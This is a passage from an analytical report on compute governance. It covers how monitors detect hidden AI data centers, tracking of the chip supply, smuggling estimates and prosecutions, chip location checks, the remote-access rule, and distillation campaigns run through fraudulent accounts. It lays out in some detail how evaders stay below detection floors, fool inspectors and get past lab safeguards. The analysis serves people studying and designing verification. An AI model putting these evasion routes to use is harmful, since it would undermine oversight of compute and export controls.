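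Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size by counting its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for the power available to computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

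Amazon's standard data center poses a bigger problem for monitors because it can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack of chips uses more power, but an evader could accept some inefficiency to keep the exterior plain.

### What the public surveys have found

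Epoch AI's survey of data centers covered 13 large US sites when it launched in November 2025. Those sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By mid-September 2026, the survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and the survey now covers 96 sites.

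Coverage has therefore tripled in about a year, which is impressive for a small research group working mostly from public sources. Because the search usually starts from company announcements, news reports and existing databases, coverage mainly measures how much of the openly built compute the group has cataloged, not the rate at which it detects hidden sites. The search also concentrates on the largest sites. The 96 sites have 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment, an average of about 157 MW each, and Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

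Satellite images are better at checking a known site than at finding an unknown one. FAS followed the construction of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images from May 2024, five months before the project was publicly announced, showed two fenced construction yards at the site, but nothing in them indicated that it would become a data center.

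At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15. Local residents complained, xAI removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. Observers knew where to look and had a permit limit to compare with the images. FAS thinks it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centers without prior leads, because the buildings can be too generic.

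### Why detection gets harder below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size each detection method stops working. They conclude that undisguised facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) are mostly detectable. Below that size, detection becomes much harder because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
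|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | The site fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

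The 10 MW figure rests on a single classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are so few that a classifier able to find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from one analysis and that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller facilities.

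False alarms could also outnumber large data centers. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would produce about 5,900 false alarms. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023. An analyst would need permits, power records or a visit to tell which flagged buildings were data centers.

Power records alone can't identify a hidden data center either. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also use 10 MW or more around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. But images and power records fail for different reasons, so combining them narrows the list of candidates more than either would alone. For example, a data center that looks like an ordinary factory may still use a suspicious amount of power.

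Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors can't rule out the existence of actively concealed data centers with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. An operator could, for example, avoid the public grid by generating electricity on site. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state that can build such reactors could therefore power a site of that size without the grid.

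### Searching through the power grid

Where a monitor can get trustworthy data from electricity companies, it may be able to detect far smaller data centers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers sites with 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under the MIRI proposal. Including servers and cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts (kW), as much as 20 American households. That would be hard to hide in a home, so the search can focus on commercial and industrial customers.

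Utilities already look for loads smaller than a data center's. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at the peak. Parshall attributes this theft to about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters, and reduced the annual theft by more than 80%.

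Monitors found cannabis farms with loads of this size because the farms were stealing electricity, which made the total supplied exceed the total billed. An AI site that pays its bill creates no such gap, so the monitor must rely on the site's load factor, its average power draw divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, whereas a site that trains AI models around the clock has one close to 1.

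Few innocent buildings have such a steady load. Among buildings that draw more than 50 kW on average, Parshall found a typical monthly load factor above 0.9 in 6 of 796 measured buildings and in about 8 of 492,000 in a model of the national building stock. Inspectors would have about 8 innocent buildings to check across the country if the model is more representative, and roughly 3,700 if the measured buildings are. Either number is manageable, but the comparison leaves out buildings that draw between 26 and 50 kW, where the smallest AI sites would be.

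An evader can get around this by putting the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that a hidden site becomes noticeable if it uses more than a fifth of its host's power. About 235,000 US sites are large enough to hide 16 chips under this assumption. The monitor can't tell which of them are hiding chips, so inspectors must choose at random. The table shows how many inspections a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a two-year training run, if the evader is not short of chip memory.

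| Compute in the hidden run (FLOP) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Random inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller training runs are harder to find because fewer sites take part in them. As algorithms become more efficient, the monitor has to look for smaller runs, further down the table. If a capability needs 10^27 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the number of inspections needed rises about threefold a year and passes 30,000 after a little over four years. If a treaty slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, as Parshall assumes, reaching that number would take almost 12 years.

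The figures in the table are also correct only if inspectors recognize every hidden site they visit. If they missed half of those sites, they would need about twice as many visits. If an evader hid small groups of chips only in much larger businesses, finding the 10^25 run would require about 40,000 inspections a year.

Larger data centers can be hidden in fewer places. Parshall calculates that performing 10^27 FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s at a single site, drawing 32 MW. Only about 50 US industrial sites use enough power to conceal that draw, and inspectors could visit them all. Parshall's method suits a government policing companies on its own territory. It would help much less between rival states, because the inspected government could falsify the data or run the chips on an off-grid generator.

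### Under the sea

States that want to hide data centers from satellites might put them underwater, where the sea would also cool them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 to 200 MW and occupies 75 to 100 sealed capsules on the seabed.

Power and cooling would be manageable for a data center on the seabed, since undersea cables already carry far more electricity than it would need. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. Technicians often fix such failures by reconnecting or cleaning a network part by hand,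 which they couldn't do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

Microsoft's Project Natick left 864 servers on the seabed near Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. This result may not apply to AI training, because the servers had no AI chips and did not train a large model together. When one failed, the others took over its work.

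Finding such a cluster once it was running would be hard. At a depth of 35 meters, an ordinary coastal current would dilute the heat so much that the change at the surface would be indistinguishable from natural variation. Transformers would hum steadily, but an underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to pick it up. Getting that close would usually mean entering the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms there make similar sounds.

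Construction is much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same kind of pressure-resistant hulls. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and monitors can follow them by satellite. Repair ships would also have to return regularly. This helps only if somebody is already watching the shipyards and ships, because monitors would get no warning from a cable laid before the treaty.

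Teague and colleagues conclude that an evader would find it easier to build data centers underground, or disguise them as ordinary factories, than to put them on the seabed. Trucks could deliver the equipment in normal shipments, and technicians could walk in to repair it. Monitors should therefore worry more about ordinary industrial buildings than about the seabed, although a state that cared only about concealment might still choose the seabed despite its drawbacks.

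### When a run drops below the detection floor

The formula for N/D given at the start makes it possible to calculate when a single site becomes small enough to hide. Suppose that:

- the monitor reliably finds sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and this floor stays the same
- each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that
- the training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and takes place at one site
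- the capability in question needs 10^27 FLOP today, and this requirement falls threefold a year

A site at the floor can perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million operations, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The capability needs 29 times as much, or about 290,000 chips. After three years, the requirement falls 27-fold to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a few weeks later the run fits into a site that the monitor can't reliably find.

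Setting N/D equal to one in the earlier formula gives the number of years, t, until the run fits below the floor:

t = ln(N₀/D₀) / (ln g − ln d)

The numerator is the logarithm of the gap, and the denominator is the difference between the logarithms of the two rates. If the gap is 29, the need falls threefold a year (g = 3) and the floor stays fixed (d = 1), the result is 3.4/1.1, or about 3.1 years.

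| What changes | Years until the run fits below the floor |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 3.1 |
| The chips train at twice the speed, using 8-bit numbers | 2.4 |
| The evader trains for two years instead of 100 days | 1.3 |
| The site is well disguised, so the floor is 100,000 chips | 1.0 |
| The compute needed falls tenfold a year | 1.5 |
| The compute needed falls only 1.5-fold a year | 8.3 |
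| Better methods lower the floor once, to 1,000 chips | 5.2 |
| The floor falls 1.5-fold every year | 4.9 |
| The floor falls twofold every year | 8.3 |
| The floor falls threefold every year | Never |

An error in the starting gap has a fairly small effect on the date. If the classifier's true floor were 3.2 MW instead of 10 MW, the monitor would gain only about one more year. A breakthrough that lowered the floor tenfold would gain about two years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and one year if it fell tenfold a year. Monitors would have to keep making such improvements to keep detecting hidden sites indefinitely.

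Monitors also have to keep up with more efficient chips. Satellites and power meters detect heat and electricity use, not computing speed, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. If the detection floor stayed at 10 MW, the computing power that fits below it would therefore rise from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 41,000 in three years, and the run in the example would fit after 2.1 years instead of 3.1. To match both trends, monitors would have to lower the floor in megawatts 4.8-fold a year. After three years it would be about 90 kW, the power draw of a container with ordinary air conditioning.

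None of the studies above measures how fast the floor is falling. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a single point in time, and Epoch AI's growing coverage reflects more work on large, open sites. Parshall's analysis suggests that the floor could drop substantially where a government controls the grid data, but that would be a one-time improvement and would not apply to a disguised site with its own generator.

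Some limits are already below the floor, including the EU's threshold, which about 3,000 H100s can reach in three months. The calculation also covers only runs at a single site. An evader who has 290,000 chips today could divide them among 30 sites just below the floor, though the run would be less efficient. From the date in the example, the evader would no longer need to divide them.

### Why control of the chip supply holds up better

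Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding chips already hidden. They expect only the last task to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

A monitor who tracks chips from the factory doesn't have to recognize the building that houses them. Tracking a chip takes the same work whether it ends up among 100,000 others or among 16. Splitting a training run across sites doesn't help the evader, because the monitor counts all the missing chips together. The supply chain is also narrow. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

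Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

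An inspector can know who owns AI chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports. It counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, sometimes to a firm that only assembles servers. An inspector would still have to visit the owner and count the chips.

A falling compute requirement also makes this accounting harder. A million H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so today's public records can't rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP. To rule one out, the records would have to account for all but 290,000 of the 20.2 million chips (about 1.4%). After three years of the requirement falling threefold a year, they could miss only about 11,000, or one in 1,900 of today's chips. The number of missing chips that a monitor can tolerate therefore shrinks every year, even though Koopmanschap and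 Barten are right that tracking doesn't fail at any particular size of site.

*Introducing Plan A*, which proposes a treaty, reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips sit in enormous data centers or appear in the records of Nvidia and TSMC. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate for the diverted compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. These are forecasts about a hypothetical treaty, but they suggest that even very good accounting could miss enough chips for a large run.

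Supply control could weaken as the computing requirement falls, because less advanced chips become sufficient and a state might be able to make them in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data center it supplies. They leave out consumer graphics chips, which could also weaken supply control. Volunteers have already used these chips to train a small model.

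If supply control works, monitors need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. The number of chips they have to find depends on how many disappeared earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, public allegations of diverted or missing chips had reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The run in the example needs about that many.

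## The record of chip export enforcement

Most of those missing chips were Nvidia processors that companies may not send to China without a US license. Smugglers, Chinese AI developers and American officials have been reacting to one another over such chips since October 2022. This is the closest thing to a real contest between compute monitoring and evasion, but it mainly tests the tracking of chips through the supply chain, because American officials have no right to inspect data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the restricted chips isn't illegal in China.

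### Moves and answers since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of chip export controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports of all advanced chips with certain technical characteristics, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia responded legally by designing a chip, the H20, that stayed within them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States required a license for that chip too in April 2025.

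Other responses were illegal. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought smuggling was still fairly small but would grow. By summer 2024, reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* had counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces, and one seller told the *New York Times* about a single order of 2,000 chips. After the H20 restriction, smugglers moved over $1 billion in AI chips between April and July 2025, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Epoch AI cites. The US government lifted the restriction that July, but China then limited H20 imports.

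American policy tightened unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies could also legally rent the same chips in other countries until the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this on 19 November 2026, four years after the first controls.

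### How many chips got through

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many times using random values for the unknown quantities to show how widely it could vary. The simulation covered two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large volumes from server builders or chip makers, and send some of the chips to China.

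CNAS also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Demand is easier to establish. By 2025, developers had trained 22 notable models entirely in China on hardware they disclosed, and only two of these models used Chinese chips.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for mistaken allegations, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handled and got about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

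| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

(All figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals as Epoch AI reports them. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on Chinese technology.)

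The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

Epoch AI's median estimates also suggest that smugglers gained more computing power from better chips than from additional ones. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total computing power tripled. The difference comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which reached the Chinese gray market within months of becoming available. A customs service that counted only chips would have underestimated the growth in smuggled computing power.

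### The prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts eleven people charged in four federal cases between November 2025 and October 2026. The cases involve about $974 million in chips, servers and payments, although prosecutors measured the amounts in different ways.

| Case | Amount | Route or disguise, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.9 million in payments | A company with a real estate name sent 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand |
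| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million, including attempted exports | Labels such as "adapter modules" |
| Super Micro employees | $510 million | Servers went to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, then to China |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million | Servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, then to China |

The Super Micro case is the most important. On 19 March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker. The alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026). A pass-through company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors allege that most of what it ordered through the defendants went to China. They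 say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Six days after the Super Micro charges were announced, prosecutors charged three more people over an alleged attempt to send chips through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).

On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the Super Micro case and alleged that some servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly got past US inspections by showing inspectors dummy servers, replicas of machines that had already left for China. If the allegations are true, inspectors visited the right place and counted the right number of machines, but had no way to tell whether the machines were real.

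Megaspeed had come under suspicion earlier because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving 50,000 unexplained. Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because the leak was probably at the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

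### Why more arrests don't mean better detection

The number of smuggled chips that investigators uncover depends on both how many are smuggled and what share is detected, so a rise in that number doesn't by itself show that detection has improved. Suppose investigators uncover 50,000 chips one year and 100,000 the next. If smugglers moved 200,000 chips each year, the detection rate doubled from 25% to 50%, but if smuggling grew from 200,000 chips to 800,000, the rate halved from 25% to 12.5%.

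Nobody has measured what share of diverted chips is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, based partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10–80%, and a footnote gives 10–60%. Publicly alleged diversions come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. This implies that about 350,000 were diverted in total if the detection rate is 80%, or 2.8 million if it is 10%, before any discount for mistaken allegations.

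Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000, so a single indictment can double a year's total. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but if the December allegations are right, some servers may appear in both.

Delay also distorts the trend. Chips smuggled in 2025 may not appear in an indictment until 2027, which makes smuggling in the most recent year look rarer than it was. Investigators may also detect a violation well before an indictment. BIS, for example, had put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company long before the Super Micro case became public. Catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments, so investigators may eventually discover a much larger share of illegal shipments than they stop in time.

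Two independent lists of shipments would give a better estimate. Suppose reporters in China trace 100 shipments, prosecutors trace 60, and 15 are on both lists. Prosecutors then found 15% of the reporters' shipments. If the lists are independent, prosecutors probably found about 15% of all shipments, which implies a total of 400. Repeating this every year would reveal any trend. Epoch AI has evidence of both kinds, but can't tell how many chips appear in both. Large operations are also more likely to attract both reporters and prosecutors, which would make the estimated detection rate too high.

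### Locating a chip by signal delay

A monitor could avoid most of this guesswork by asking each exported chip to prove where it is. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software for this purpose. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy out of it, and the monitor knows the matching public key.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
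3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
5. The monitor converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d satisfies:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away, or 600 if the evader has a link that carries signals at the full speed of light. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is roughly 2,000 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber, or 13 at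 the speed of light.

A reply after 30 milliseconds is less informative. The chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers from the server, which includes southern China, or it could be in Malaysia on a slow connection. An evader can add delay but can't remove it, so the test can prove that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area further. Near a border, the monitor needs a server close by. A data center 150 kilometers from China, with a server right next to it, has to reply within 1.5 milliseconds to prove that it is outside.

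The test would have exposed the dummy servers, which have no keys to sign with. But an evader who extracts a chip's key can have another machine near the server reply in the chip's place, so the method is only as secure as the hardware that protects the key.

Smuggled chips would probably not reply to a location check, and investigators would have to find out why. If a million chips are due to report each quarter and 2% don't reply because of faults or repairs, investigators have 20,000 innocent cases to rule out. The check also can't detect a chip that stays in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over the internet.

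The basic technology for verifying a chip's location already exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software, which customers could choose to install, that used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reports that the White House science adviser has confirmed that the administration is exploring the idea. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* expected industry to resist the bill because of its cost and complexity. On 3 December 2026, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun.

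BIS may not need a new law to require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. CNAS notes that it could already make this a condition of an export license. Since November, exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have needed a license unless the recipient's parent company is American, so BIS could now apply this condition in several of the main transit countries.

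### Paying insiders to report

The Super Micro scheme allegedly involved company employees, brokers and whoever set up the replicas, so many people could have reported it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

CNAS supports the idea and compares it to the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays the same shares. That program has paid out $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies that its tips led to penalties of between about $7 billion and $22 billion. CNAS thinks several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. A whistleblower in such a case would have received $20 million to $60 million, more than most smugglers would pay to keep an employee quiet.

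However, the reward is a share of the fine, so it is worth nothing if the government can't collect. The US attorney in the Texas case described Hao Global as "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", and some of the defendants in the Super Micro case are fugitives. Rewards should therefore work best inside server makers, distributors and cloud companies with substantial assets. CNAS would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, but these lawsuits have the same weakness.

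### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without smuggling them by renting access. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley explains that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The later chip controls therefore covered the hardware but not its remote use.

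The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered or have a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license. The rule also covers chips that left the United States before a data center took on Chinese customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

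"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the pace used earlier, that many chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and 38 days to reach 10^24.

The rule addresses the accounting problem of the eight logs by adding up the computing power of "linked" data centers that share work as a unified whole. It is less clear how the rule applies when one customer rents from several unrelated companies. Eight providers with 750 H100s each could together complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 48 days, or 72 if splitting the run raised the compute needed by half. No single provider would exceed the limit unless BIS treated the customer's own software as the link. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and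 the method of adding up computing power across sites key issues for public comment.

Enforcement depends on what suppliers and data center operators know about their customers. A front company can hide the real tenant of a data center as effectively as the real buyer of a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires operators to check direct and indirect ownership, and threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but an operator that relies on this exemption has to know what the chips are doing, so the problem of recognizing workloads applies here too.

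The first reported effects are large, but they are forecasts. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship, a model with about three trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until 2027. Both accounts come from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect. Companies that oppose the controls also have a reason to exaggerate the damage, though supporters could cite the same figures as proof that the controls work.

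On 23 November, Z.AI released a model based on an older one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If so, better algorithms made up for some of the missing chips.

### Copying a model through its public service

A company that is short of chips can also turn to distillation. This isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The laboratories do the monitoring, and customers evade it by hiding who they are or what the answers are for.

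In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which could easily pass for ordinary use. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

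Far less data can be useful. In a November 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a model with 72 billion parameters. They published their method, so this was not a covert campaign. But the smallest campaign Anthropic reported was 30 times as large, so its detections are weak evidence of whether it could find a careful customer who needed only a few thousand answers.

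The Shanghai paper is one of more than 300 documents in a Reuters review that appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026 and publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September. One US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

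The laboratories may now be gaining on those who evade their safeguards. One anonymous source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's flagship model. The claim rests on this one account, but Z.AI would have little reason to invent it. Unlike BIS, OpenAI and Anthropic can also examine every request to their own services and close an account without going to court or needing a new law.

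### How long each answer took

| Workaround | In use by | Main answer | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip designed to fit the limits (legal) | 2024 | License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | About a year | Law |
| Resale through Southeast Asia | Mid-2024 | License requirement for transit countries, November 2026 | Over two years | Law and staffing |
| The alleged Super Micro scheme | 2024 | Charges, March 2026 | Up to two years | Staffing and investigation |
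| Renting chips abroad (legal) | October 2022 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Four years | Law |
| Distillation | Late 2024 | Account closures and safeguards, 2026 | Over a year | Technology |

The delays are approximate, and the judgments about obstacles are debatable. For resale, the government issued a rule that addressed the problem, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but about 18 months of the delay resulted from the decision not to enforce it. An opinion piece in CyberScoop likewise blames legal loopholes and a failure to seriously enforce existing laws.

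Staffing affected enforcement throughout. CNAS calculated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spends on enforcing export controls in a year. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while the bureau took on the chip controls and sanctions against Russia. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

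Evaders responded much faster. The servers in the $510 million part of the Super Micro case allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, just as the H20 restriction began. The main cost of evasion was the higher price of smuggled chips, which sold for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, algorithmic progress makes up for a doubled chip price in less than eight months, well before most of the responses in the table arrived.

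AI played little part in either the smuggling or the efforts to stop it. The alleged schemes relied on shell companies, false labels and replica machines, and investigators uncovered them through shipping records and stock counts. Better software could help BIS find suspicious buyers sooner, but it would not have shortened the four-year delay in acting on rented chips, because that business was legal and widely known.

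## The cybersecurity record

AI played little part in chip smuggling, but attackers and defenders of computer systems both already use it. It can speed up four parts of their work by different amounts: finding a flaw in software, fixing it, breaking in through it, and noticing a break-in. If tools find flaws twice as fast but repairs take as long as before, more known flaws will be unfixed at any given time.

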